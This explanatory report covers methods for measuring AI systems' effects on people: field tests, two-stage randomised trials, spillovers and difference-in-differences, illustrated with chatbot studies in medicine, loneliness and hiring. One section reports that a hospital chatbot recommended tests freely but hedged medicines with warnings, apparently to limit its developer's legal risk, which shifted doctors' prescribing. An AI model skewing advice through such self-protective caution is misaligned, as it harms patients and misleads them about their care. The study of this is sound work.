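A field test with 19 people is unlikely to include anyone recovering from an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried a cheaper way to look for risks to such people. They used scripted questions and varied what the evaluator knew about the person asking.

The researchers put 48 questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Healthcare and financial advice professionals wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. The evaluator rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without a profile and then with one.

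The same answers averaged about 5, or "safe", when the evaluator had no client profile, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when the evaluator knew that the client was highly vulnerable. This happened with all three models and both subjects. For clients with low vulnerability, the ratings rose slightly. Ratings given without a profile therefore seem close to those for a fairly comfortable client.

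One profile is of a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended a calorie deficit, weekly weighing and regular waist measurements, which is ordinary advice for most adults but could cause her to relapse. It did suggest that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional, but only at the end.

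Their other worked example is less convincing. A single father with an income of $18,000 a year and $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the answer told him to put the money in a savings account, where it would earn far less than his debt costs him. But the answer suggested the savings account only while he was deciding, and its next step was to pay off any debt charging more than 7 or 8 per cent.

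The size of the fall from 5 to 3 is also uncertain, because the evaluator was an AI model, OpenAI's o3, and nobody checked its ratings against human experts' ratings. Its instructions for rating with a profile allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability, so up to half of the two-point fall could come from the instructions. The example of the girl with anorexia is better evidence than the average because it doesn't depend on the scale.

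In practice, people often mention their circumstances when they ask for advice. Kempermann and colleagues tested whether that would solve the problem by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. In one version, these were the facts that 100 regular chatbot users per topic said they would be most likely to mention, and in the other, they were the facts that professionals considered most relevant.

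Disclosure helped highly vulnerable users but did not close the gap between ratings with and without the profile. With the five facts that professionals chose, the gap fell from about 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9 for financial advice, and from about 2.2 to between 1.3 and 1.4 for health advice. The facts that users chose did about as well because the two lists were nearly the same, sharing an average of 4.5 facts out of five for health.

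So people were not leaving out the obviously important facts. A more likely reason is that five of the 14 facts in each profile are too few, because the danger for a vulnerable person often comes from a combination, such as a low income together with children and no relatives who could lend money. A model can also mention a fact in its reply without changing its advice. A third possible reason is the one-point allowance in the instructions, which is large enough to explain the whole remaining gap for financial advice and most of it for health. An experiment that disclosed all 14 facts, with human experts rating the answers, would help separate these explanations.

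The method is still an inexpensive way for developers to find dangerous answers before release. It can't show how often a girl in that position would ask such a question, or what she would do with the reply.

### Chatbots and medical decisions

To learn what people do with an AI system's replies, researchers have to let people talk to the system themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache. They then had to name conditions that might explain it and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

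The researchers assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, three language models available in 2024. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People with a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | About 47% |
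| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | About the same as people with a model |

The models alone performed far better than the participants, yet participants who used them were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a condition. A scripted test would have produced only the first column of results.

The knowledge was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the whole scenario. Participants often left out details, as real patients do when they don't know which symptoms matter. Second, participants left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models tended to offer several possibilities, and participants had no good way to tell which were right.

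Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two participants used similar terms to describe the symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to get emergency care.

The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61 per cent of the time, so a developer relying on them would have thought its chatbot much more useful than it was.

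All three models are now old, so the result is weaker evidence about today's chatbots. But higher scores on medical exams would not be enough to change it, because the old models already named a relevant condition in nearly every scenario. Newer models would have to get more information out of people and give them advice that is easier to act on. A small sign of this difficulty appears in the work of Kempermann and colleagues, who used models from 2025. The answer about the inheritance asked for the man's debts and savings, but only after several screens of general advice. Repeating the trial with current chatbots, the same scenarios and a new control group would show whether the result still holds, and would be worth the expense given how many people now ask chatbots about their health.

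The trial was also artificial because the participants were only pretending to be ill. A person with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to type much. This affects the absolute figures more than the comparison between groups, since the control group was pretending too.

### Two weeks without AI

Loneliness develops over weeks, so studying it takes longer than running a medical scenario, which lasts a few minutes. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day.

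The one-day group was meant to make the comparison fairer, because a control group that gave up nothing might have guessed the purpose of the study more easily or lost interest in it. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages, including from their phones.

Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 per cent of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of conversation topics. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether using ChatGPT for practical tasks, such as recipes and emails, affects people's social lives.

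The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. A difference of 0.10 would move someone from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th.

| Outcome | Effect of fourteen days without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the study | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
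| Social interactions in daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Zhao and colleagues report in their summary that people also spent significantly more time socialising. The average difference over the two weeks was not significant, but the difference grew significantly during that time. They found no effect on emotional state or general well-being.

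The most likely explanation is that people who can't ask ChatGPT sometimes ask each other. In written answers, 7.7 per cent of the fourteen-day group said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI, and 18.8 per cent described seeking more contact in general. About 42 per cent noticed little or no change. The effect on loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not vary with how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day. The lack of variation with daily use slightly weakens the explanation, since heavy users should have had more questions to take elsewhere.

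The evidence for the effect on loneliness is suggestive but not strong. Zhao and colleagues planned a study large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the size of the one they found. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,570 people in each to detect a difference of 0.10 reliably. Zhao and colleagues gained precision by surveying the same people several times, but their main statistical model differed from the one they had registered in advance. An analysis of the registered kind, with a correction for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction.

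Loneliness was also self-reported, and participants knew which group they were in. Someone who has just gone two weeks without AI may want to believe the break helped. The follow-up result makes it less likely that this bias explains the whole effect, but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result is unflattering to its product.

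Even if the effect is real, the arrival of ChatGPT may not have made people lonelier by the same amount. A person who gives up AI for two weeks has an unusual experience to talk about, and everyone around her still has access. The experiment also didn't study the colleagues who answered her questions. They may have enjoyed the company or resented the interruption, and measuring that requires a different design.

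### Signs of a poor field test

The rail operator could field-test the ranker before deciding whether to buy it. Whether it runs the test itself or reads a vendor's report, it can look for four warning signs.

One problem is that the testers may not resemble the people who will use the system. The operator might ask for volunteers and get the screeners who like new software. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt they couldn't manage without it were probably not in the study. A report should compare the testers with the expected users on whatever is likely to affect the result. For the ranker, that would include age, sex, experience of the job and attitude to software.

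Artificial stakes are harder to avoid. NIST's field testers received instructions that began "Suppose you want to plan a meal", and afterwards rated how likely they were to cook it. Nobody had to eat the meal, even if the plan overlooked a nut allergy. If the operator tests screeners on old applications, the screeners will know that their mistakes can't affect who gets a job. They may read more carefully because someone is watching, or less carefully because nothing depends on their decisions. The operator could instead use live vacancies and hide the ranking for a random half of the batches. Two independent readers would check every batch before any rejections went out, which would protect the applicants and provide a standard for comparing the two halves.

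A test can also be too short. In the deactivation experiment, the fourteen-day group reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, but only in the survey two weeks after the experiment ended, so a study that stopped on the last day would have missed this. A two-day trial of the ranker would miss any later decline in how carefully screeners check it. The operator should measure at least twice, with enough time between for the novelty to wear off.

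Dropout distorts results most when it differs between groups. In the deactivation experiment, 86 per cent of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group. Payment may be one reason, since the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. If the extra people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the remaining members would be lonelier on average than the full group, and giving up AI would seem to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

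Dropout alone probably doesn't explain the difference of 0.10, although it could have exaggerated it. By a rough calculation, the extra people who left would have had to do about three quarters of a standard deviation better than those who stayed to produce the whole difference, and that is a large gap.

In the operator's test, the screeners most likely to stop using the ranker are those who find it unhelpful, so a report on only those who continue would be too favourable. The operator should keep measuring the work of screeners who stop, and count them in the group it first assigned them to. A vendor's report should also give the number who stop, which is one of the most useful figures in the test.

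## Measuring effects on people who do not use the system

An ordinary randomised trial is badly suited to studying bystanders, such as the colleagues who answered questions for people giving up AI. It uses people without the system to estimate what life was like before the system arrived. That estimate is unreliable if one person's access changes another person's outcome, which statisticians call interference.

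Suppose 100 people apply for a job and the employer interviews ten. Researchers give a random half of the applicants an AI writing assistant, and eight of the ten interviews go to that half. The interview rate is 16 per cent with the assistant and 4 per cent without it, a gain of 12 percentage points. But the employer still interviews only ten people, so if all 100 applicants had the assistant, their average chance would be 10 per cent, the same as if none of them had it. The assistant also affected the control group, which received two interviews instead of the five it could have expected if nobody had the assistant.

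Interference can also hide a benefit. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Vazquez-Bare, 2019) reanalysed a trial in Bogotá of payments meant to keep children in school. The trial assigned payments child by child, so one child could get them while a sibling did not. In 168 families with three registered children, a payment to one child raised that child's attendance by 16.4 points and each unpaid sibling's by 14.6 points, compared with families in which no child had a payment. Simply comparing children who had a payment with those who did not gives a difference of only 0.6 points, which would suggest that the payments did almost nothing.

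Trials of AI at work have the same weakness. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms, a random half of whom were given Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Those workers spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. The result doesn't show whether their colleagues also saved time or had to spend longer reading AI-drafted messages. Workers whose close colleagues had more access showed no clear difference, but the trial did not randomise colleagues' access. Even in the teams with more access, an average of only 37 per cent of close colleagues had Copilot, and Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed effects on whole teams.

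### Randomising twice

The remedy is to randomise in two stages. Researchers first randomly assign each group, such as a town, a saturation (the share of its members who will get access), and then randomly choose which members get it. Groups with a saturation of zero provide the untouched comparison that an ordinary trial lacks.

In a hypothetical study, an employment agency tests an AI tool that finds vacancies and drafts applications. It gives the tool to nobody in some towns and to a random half of job seekers in others, and six months later it counts who has found work.

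| Share who found work | Towns without the tool | Towns where half have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | None | 36% |
| People without access | 30% | 26% |
| Everyone | 30% | 31% |

*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard definitions, which Hudgens and Halloran proposed in 2008. In the notation used here, s is the saturation, W(s) is the average outcome of people with access at that saturation, and N(s) is the average outcome of people without access. N(0) is the average outcome in towns where no one has access.

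| Effect | Formula | Example, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | W(s) − N(s) | 36 − 26 = 10 |
| Gain over untouched towns | W(s) − N(0) | 36 − 30 = 6 |
| Spillover on people without access | N(s) − N(0) | 26 − 30 = −4 |
| Average effect on everyone | s × W(s) + (1 − s) × N(s) − N(0) | 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 26 − 30 = 1 |

An ordinary trial in one of the half-covered towns would measure the direct effect, which is 10 points. This is how much a job seeker gains from having the tool once half the town has it, but it is not the tool's contribution to employment. In a town with 1,000 job seekers, 180 of the 500 people with access find work, compared with 150 if nobody had the tool. Of the 500 without access, 130 find work, also compared with 150. The tool therefore puts 10 more people in work, rather than the 50 we would get by applying the 10-point effect to all 500 users. Two thirds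 of the users' gain of 30 jobs came at the expense of non-users.

A trial of cash grants in Kenya showed this pattern. Haushofer and Shapiro gave about $400 to a random half of the households in randomly chosen villages, and Aronow and colleagues report monthly consumption three years later. Households with a grant consumed $235, their neighbours without one $188, and households in villages without grants $217. Recipients therefore consumed $47 more than their neighbours (the direct effect) and $18 more than households in villages without grants, while the neighbours consumed $29 less than households in those villages (the spillover). Average consumption in the villages with grants was $211, slightly below that in the villages without them, so a comparison only within the villages with grants would have greatly overstated the programme's benefit.

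Help with finding a job can harm people who don't get it. In a French trial by Crépon and colleagues, which Aronow and colleagues summarise, job seekers without placement help were less likely to find stable work in cities where others got it than in areas where no one did.

The effects can also change with the share of people who have the tool. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, tested a website that recommended occupations and vacancies to unemployed people. Where fewer than half of job seekers had the advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5 to 9.5 per cent. Where the share was higher, Altmann and colleagues found that recipients harmed one another's chances because they applied for similar vacancies. The invented trial likewise can't show what would happen if every job seeker in a town had the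 tool. To find out, the agency would need some towns where everyone has it.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

The best example of a two-stage trial of generative AI comes from a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to a medical chatbot before an appointment changes what the doctor does. Each doctor's patients formed one group. For a month in the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 117 doctors to an "exposed" group and 62 to an "unexposed" group. When a patient booked online with an exposed doctor, the system offered the chatbot with a probability of one half. It never offered the chatbot to the unexposed doctors' patients.

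| Group | Visits | Could use the chatbot | Doctor saw patients who had used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5,828 | Yes | Yes |
| Control | 5,838 | No | Yes |
| Unexposed | 6,010 | No | No |

Patients booked about a day ahead on average, and those in the treatment group got a link to the chatbot straight away. They could use it to describe their symptoms and ask questions before the consultation, which typically lasted nine minutes.

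Among the exposed doctors' patients, offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from nearly 90 per cent. It raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from a little over 20 per cent. Total spending hardly changed, as patients spent less on medicines and apparently more on tests.

These are effects of the offer, and patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17.1 per cent. Comparing those visits with the rest would not give the effect of using it, because the users were more often young, male and employed, and might have had fewer prescriptions anyway. The random offer avoids this problem. Its effect is an average over users and non-users:

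effect of the offer = (share who use it × effect on users) + (share who don't × effect on non-users)

If the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it, the last term is zero. The effect on users is then −4.6 / 0.171, or about −27 points, for prescriptions and 2.7 / 0.171, or about 16 points, for tests. Chen and colleagues get the same figures from a fuller model. Their standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 19 to 34 points for the fall in prescriptions.

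That range doesn't allow for the assumption being wrong. The hospital sent the treatment group a separate message urging them to use the chatbot. Some patients may have read it, ignored the link and still prepared more carefully for the visit or looked up their symptoms elsewhere. If this lowered prescribing among non-users by 1 point, the effect on users would be (4.6 − 0.829) / 0.171, or about 22 points instead of 27.

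This possibility deserves attention because the conversations were short. The logs contain 1,192 patient messages from 956 visits, so most users probably sent only one. A fall of 27 points would be a large effect for one message and one reply. A future trial could measure the effect of a reminder alone by reminding some patients to prepare for their visit without offering them a chatbot. Even if the 27-point estimate is right, it applies to patients who choose to use a chatbot when a hospital offers one, and the other 83 per cent might respond differently.

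### Effects on the doctors' other patients

A doctor who often meets patients with doubts about antibiotics may start prescribing fewer to everyone. To look for this spillover, Chen and colleagues compared the control group with the unexposed group. Patients in neither group had the chatbot, but the control group's doctors also saw patients who did. They found no significant differences in prescribing, testing or return visits. After the month ended, the exposed doctors' overall practice also looked the same as their unexposed colleagues'.

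With a spillover close to zero, the average effect on all the exposed doctors' patients in the trial is about half the effect of the offer, or 2.3 fewer prescriptions per 100 visits.

The result is weak evidence about what would happen if most patients used chatbots. Only half of the exposed doctors' patients in the trial could use the chatbot, and 17.1 per cent of that half did, so about 8.5 per cent of these patients had used it before their visit. That is eight or nine visits per doctor in a month. The share among all the doctors' patients was probably smaller, because the trial excluded patients without an online booking, who make up about a third of the hospital's outpatient visits. If exposed doctors saw the usual number of them, about 6 per cent of all their patients had used the chatbot.

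A doctor has little reason to change a routine for two such patients a week. If half of all patients arrived with advice against antibiotics, the doctor might well prescribe them less often to everyone, or order a test at the start to avoid an argument. Offering the chatbot to every patient would not have tested this, because only 17 per cent would have used it if take-up had stayed the same. Researchers who want to study heavy use have to raise take-up as well as access, for instance by having patients use the chatbot in the waiting room.

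The comparison would also miss any effect that reached both groups of doctors. The treatment group had about 157 more visits with tests than it would have had without the chatbot, which is too few to matter in a hospital with some 900 outpatient visits a day. With heavy use, the additional tests could lengthen the laboratory queue for everyone, including the unexposed doctors' patients, and the difference in waiting time between the two groups would still be zero. Only a trial across several hospitals could detect the delay.

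Chen and colleagues conclude that unequal access to AI may lead directly to unequal benefits, since people without the chatbot gained nothing from other people's use. This assumes the changes are benefits, and they accept that the effect on welfare is unclear. Prescribing fewer antibiotics would help patients who didn't need them but harm those who did. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, which could mean they were healthier or just less inclined to come back.

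The doctors are affected non-users because they treated patients who had used the chatbot but never used it themselves. In a survey afterwards, 37 per cent of exposed doctors described communication with patients as very smooth, compared with 31 per cent of the others, though with only 171 doctors this difference could be due to chance. But only about 85 per cent of patients offered the chatbot intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90 per cent of the control group. Only 13 per cent of patients answered the survey, and those offered the chatbot were less likely to answer, so this difference may partly reflect who replied.

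### How the chatbot's caution reached prescriptions

The chatbot's advice leaned the same way as the doctors' decisions. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the chatbot's replies. When the chatbot mentioned tests, it recommended them without any warning 95 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for antibiotics and 4 per cent for traditional Chinese medicine. It also usually brought up these subjects itself. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11 per cent of their messages, and the chatbot did in 59 per cent of its replies.

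Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers limiting their legal risk. A company might be sued if its model recommended a harmful drug, whereas patients and insurers pay for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective. When the researchers gave six other models the patients' opening messages, all six recommended tests far more freely than medicines. The share of medicine mentions without a warning ranged from 10 to 56 per cent, which is hard to explain if the models were all just reporting the same medical evidence. Some of the range comes from the classification, however, which counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations.

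There is fairly good evidence for the next step, in which patients pass the chatbot's advice on to their doctors. The researchers asked doctors whether medical knowledge that patients pick up elsewhere is helpful. Among doctors who called it very helpful, offering the chatbot reduced prescribing by about 10 points and raised testing by about 9. Among the rest, prescribing fell by 3.5 points and testing barely changed. We would expect this pattern if patients repeated the advice and some doctors listened. About four in five surveyed users said they had told their doctor about the chatbot.

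But the trial did not vary how cautious the chatbot was. Patients who have thought about their symptoms for a day might want fewer drugs and more tests whatever a chatbot tells them. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning patients to either a cautious chatbot or one that discusses the risks of tests as frankly as those of drugs. If the increase in testing disappeared with the second chatbot, the first chatbot's caution would be the cause. This trial would also help developers, who could otherwise change prescribing at thousands of hospitals through a setting they adopted for legal reasons.

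### Choosing groups and saturations

A two-stage trial works only if spillovers stay inside the groups, an assumption called partial interference. Suppose some job seekers in the half-covered towns take jobs in untouched towns nearby, where 29 per cent of people then find work instead of 30. The estimated spillover shrinks from minus 4 points to minus 3, and the average gain appears to double from 1 point to 2. The agency should use whole commuting areas as its groups, or leave a gap between towns with the tool and towns without it.

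Larger groups contain more of the spillover, but there are fewer of them. If a tool changes a single national market, there may be no unaffected group, and researchers then have to rely on before-and-after comparisons.

Some spillovers follow friendships instead of boundaries. Aronow and colleagues describe a trial of an anti-bullying programme in New Jersey schools in which researchers first asked students whom they spent time with. They could then compare students whose friends took part with students whose friends did not. The comparison depends on an accurate record of friendships. If a student leaves out a friend who took part, researchers will wrongly count that student among those whose friends did not, and will usually underestimate the spillover.

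Most analyses also assume that only the number of people with access matters, not who they are. In the job-search trial, a waiter without the tool loses little if 50 nurses have it, but may lose a lot if 50 other waiters do. The agency could deal with this by randomising within each occupation, so that half of the waiters and half of the nurses in a town have access.

The saturations should depend on the decision the trial is meant to inform. An agency that is considering the tool for everyone needs some towns at or near 100 per cent. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2022) uses the example of a trial in India that offered public health insurance to 90, 70 or 50 per cent of households in different villages. The trial could show whether households without the offer did better or worse as more of their neighbours received it.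 It could not show how those households compared with people in villages where no one received the offer, because it included no such villages.

Each additional saturation also leaves fewer groups for every comparison. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018) prove in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* that a design that is better at identifying spillovers is worse at detecting a treatment's average effect. The agency would probably do best with three saturations: none, half and all. A simulated population could help it choose the middle value.

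### How many groups a trial needs

Measuring a spillover takes many groups, because people in the same town share its economy. If a factory closes, hundreds of job seekers do badly at once, and interviewing more of them adds little information. Jiang and colleagues derive full formulas for the number of groups. A rough version for comparing people without access in two sets of towns is:

towns in each set = 15.7 × v × (r + (1 − r) / m) / d²

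Here d is the spillover to detect, v is the variance of the outcome, and m is the number of people without access whom the researchers follow in each town. The intraclass correlation, r, is the share of the variance that lies between towns. The constant 15.7 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

In the example, d is 0.04 and v is about 0.2. If r is 0.02 and the agency follows 100 people in each town, it needs 59 towns in each set, or 11,800 people in total. If it follows 1,000 people in each town, it still needs 42 towns in each set, or 84,000 people. Adding towns therefore increases precision much more efficiently than following more people in each town.

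The average effect is even harder to detect, because it is only 1 point. With 200 job seekers in each town, the agency would need roughly 800 towns in each set to detect it. A trial of realistic size could therefore show that the tool harms people without access but not whether the towns gained overall. The agency should report the range of average effects that fit the data and not describe a statistically insignificant result as "no effect".

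The rail operator has only 20 recruitment regions. If it gave an AI writing assistant to half of the applicants in ten of them, then on the same assumptions it could reliably detect only a spillover of about 10 points or more on the other applicants' chances. It would do better to pool its data with other employers.

### Tests for a small number of groups

Formulas like this one rely on approximations that can fail when there are only a few groups at each saturation. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, offer tests that remain valid with any number of groups. They use an idea from the statistician Ronald Fisher. If the saturation made no difference to people without access, swapping the towns' saturation labels would not change those people's outcomes. Researchers can then calculate every result that chance could have produced and see how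 unusual the actual result is.

Researchers testing the hypothesis of no spillover can't simply redo the whole random assignment, because that would give the tool to some people who had lacked it. The hypothesis doesn't determine how those people would have done with the tool, so their outcomes would be unknown. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in four steps.

1. Before the assignment, fix how many people without access to use from each town, choosing a number that will be available at either saturation.
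2. After the assignment, pick that many at random from those without access, and calculate the share who found work in each town.
3. Keep these shares fixed, swap the saturation labels among the towns in every possible way, and calculate the difference between the two sets each time.
4. Count how often the difference is at least as extreme as the real one. That proportion is the p-value.

Suppose 24 and 26 per cent of the selected people find work in two towns with a saturation of 60 per cent, and 29 and 31 per cent do in two towns with a saturation of 20 per cent. The average difference between the high- and low-saturation towns is minus 5 percentage points. Of the six ways to assign two towns to each saturation, only the actual one gives a difference that low, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the lowest possible with four towns. The lowest possible p-value falls to 0.05 with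 three towns at each saturation (20 possible assignments) and to about 0.014 with four at each (70 possible assignments).

The test is exact for the hypothesis that nobody without access gained or lost anything. That hypothesis is false if some people gained and others lost by the same amount, even though the average spillover would be zero. Liu and colleagues have a version of the test for the average, but it is reliable only with many groups. They also provide a test of whether outcomes for people without access move steadily in one direction as saturation rises, which would help an agency that suspects a tipping point. In data from a cash-transfer trial in Malawi, their tests did not reject any of the hypotheses they examined, but the trial had few areas at each saturation, so this is weak evidence that there were no spillovers.

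### People who never agreed to take part

These trials can harm people who did not enrol in them. If the agency ran its trial in 59 half-covered towns with 200 job seekers each, a spillover of minus 4 points would mean that 236 people without the tool missed out on work, while 354 people with the tool found work because of it. The 236 did not agree to this and could not have withdrawn. Nobody could compensate them individually, because nobody can tell which of the unsuccessful job seekers would otherwise have found a job.

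The best defence of such a trial is that the agency would otherwise launch the tool everywhere. People without access would then suffer the same losses in many more towns, and nobody would know. This defence is much weaker if the tool would exist only for the trial. The defence also requires the agency to be willing to withdraw or change the tool if the results are bad.

Some precautions take little effort. The agency can use employment records it already holds instead of collecting new personal data about people who never signed up. It can announce the trial in every town and ask an organisation of unemployed people to review the plan, including the number of jobs that people without access might lose. It can also agree in advance to end the trial early if the loss reaches a set level, although detecting a loss of 4 points would require data from most of the 118 towns. Giving people without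 access some other help, such as more time with an adviser, would be fairer to them but would hide part of the spillover. The agency could offer that help in only some of the towns to learn whether it makes up for the loss.

The hospital trial raised a milder version of the problem. A review board at Peking University approved it, but the doctors did not know during that month that researchers were studying their decisions. Telling them beforehand might have changed how they prescribed, which is a reasonable argument for waiting. That reason doesn't apply to telling them afterwards, or to showing them the results before a hospital uses those results to judge their work.

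## Measuring changes in a whole market or institution

Trials that randomise whole towns or doctors need some groups that the system hasn't reached. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and soon afterwards job applicants almost anywhere could use it. To study its effect on hiring, researchers can compare people it affected more with people it affected less. They can also model how applicants and employers behave, and calculate what would happen if only one thing changed. Written job applications are a good case for comparing these methods, because researchers have tried both on the same website.

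### Difference-in-differences

Suppose an online job platform gives a tool that writes cover letters to its premium members but not its basic members. Each group sends 10,000 applications a month. The table shows the share that lead to a callback, meaning the employer contacts the applicant.

| | Before the tool | After the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium members (with the tool) | 8% | 9% | +1 point |
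| Basic members (without it) | 6% | 5% | −1 point |

The method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with the tool:

effect = (premium after − premium before) − (basic after − basic before) = (9 − 8) − (5 − 6) = 2 percentage points

Premium members did better from the start, perhaps because they had more experience. Comparing each group with its own past removes that difference. Subtracting the basic members' change from the premium members' then removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a summer slump.

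The result is right only if the two groups' callback rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the gap between the groups was steady in the months before the launch. If the gap had already grown by half a point in premium members' favor over a similar period, the tool's effect would be closer to 1.5 points than 2.

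Interference between the groups can also mislead researchers, as it can in an ordinary trial. The figures in the table could result from a slump that cut everyone's callback rate by 1 point while the tool raised premium members' rate by 2 points, creating 200 callbacks a month. They could also result from a market with no slump, in which premium members took 100 callbacks from basic members and the tool created none. Difference-in-differences estimates an effect of 2 points in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need information about the whole market, such as what happened on a similar platform without the tool.

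### How cheap writing weakens a signal

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn about workers' ability from something that has no value to the employers in itself, provided it takes able workers less effort than others. A letter tailored to a job takes time to write, but an applicant who understands the work can write one fairly easily, while an applicant who doesn't is more likely to send every employer the same letter. The employer can therefore learn something about an applicant's ability from the letter, even if the job involves no writing.

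With AI, anyone can produce a tailored letter in seconds. Employers who can't tell which letters had help will trust all good letters less. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, use a simple model to show how this hurts applicants who write their own. In their model, an employer estimates an applicant's ability like this:

estimate = average ability + w × (letter score − average score without AI − AI's boost × chance that this letter had AI help)

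Here w is the weight an employer should give to letters. Suppose ability and unaided letters both average 50, w is 0.5, AI adds 10 points to a letter, and half of applicants have it. One applicant writes a letter that scores 65 without help. Before AI, the employer would estimate her ability at 50 + 0.5 × 15 = 57.5. If ability and luck each vary by about 10 points, a letter with that score now has a 62 per cent chance of being AI-assisted, so the estimate drops to 54.4. With AI, her letter would have scored 75, for an estimate of 58.8. Her estimate falls by about 3 points if she keeps writing without AI, which gives her a strong reason to start using it.

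Signals can also lose their value without AI. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* describes a platform where workers could mark themselves as available for at least 30 hours a week. At first, those who did so got more invitations and were more likely to sign contracts. But the claim cost nothing to make, and eventually 88.6 per cent of workers made it. By then, those who made it were barely more likely to accept an invitation than workers who claimed limited availability.

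### A tool that arrived a month after GPT-4

Freelancer.com, where employers post short online jobs and workers bid for them, launched a cover-letter tool on 19 April 2023. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had it. Cui and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to 17,759 workers. Access raised the chance of a callback by 0.43 percentage points, from about 7 per cent. Many workers with access rarely used the tool, so the estimated effect of using it is much larger, at 3.56 points, or 51 per cent of the usual callback rate.

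In the meantime, on 14 March, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which can also write cover letters. Workers who pay for a better membership may also be more likely to pay for GPT-4, in which case the parallel trends assumption would fail. Cui and colleagues estimated that access to the platform's tool raised callbacks by 0.87 points when they ignored GPT-4, but the estimate fell by half when they allowed for GPT-4 affecting the two groups differently.

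Even the smaller estimate depends on the assumption that GPT-4's effect had settled within a month. If paying members kept getting better at using GPT-4 all summer, some of the remaining 0.43 points is also due to GPT-4. The estimate is also statistically weak, and it includes any callbacks that workers without the tool lost to workers who had it.

The gain in callbacks faded after two months, although the letters stayed just as tailored. Employers may have learned to discount them. To test this, Cui and colleagues looked at all 5.5 million applications to about 107,000 jobs between January and September 2023. They scored each letter's tailoring from 0 to 1, based on how many distinctive words it shared with the job post. Before the launch, a letter that scored 0.1 higher had a 0.49-point better chance of a callback. Afterwards the advantage fell by about half, to 0.24 points. The link between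 tailoring and job offers fell by 79 per cent.

Workers used the tool for only about 17 per cent of letters after the launch. Employers couldn't tell which letters these were, so they probably also gave less weight to letters that workers had written themselves. But this part of the study compares one market before and after the launch, without comparing it to a market unaffected by the launch. The results were similar after allowing for GPT-4, but other changes that spring could have contributed.

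Employers also relied slightly more on workers' review scores, whose link with callbacks grew by 5 per cent. This favours established workers over newcomers. Employers filled about the same share of jobs as before.

### What employers used to learn from a letter

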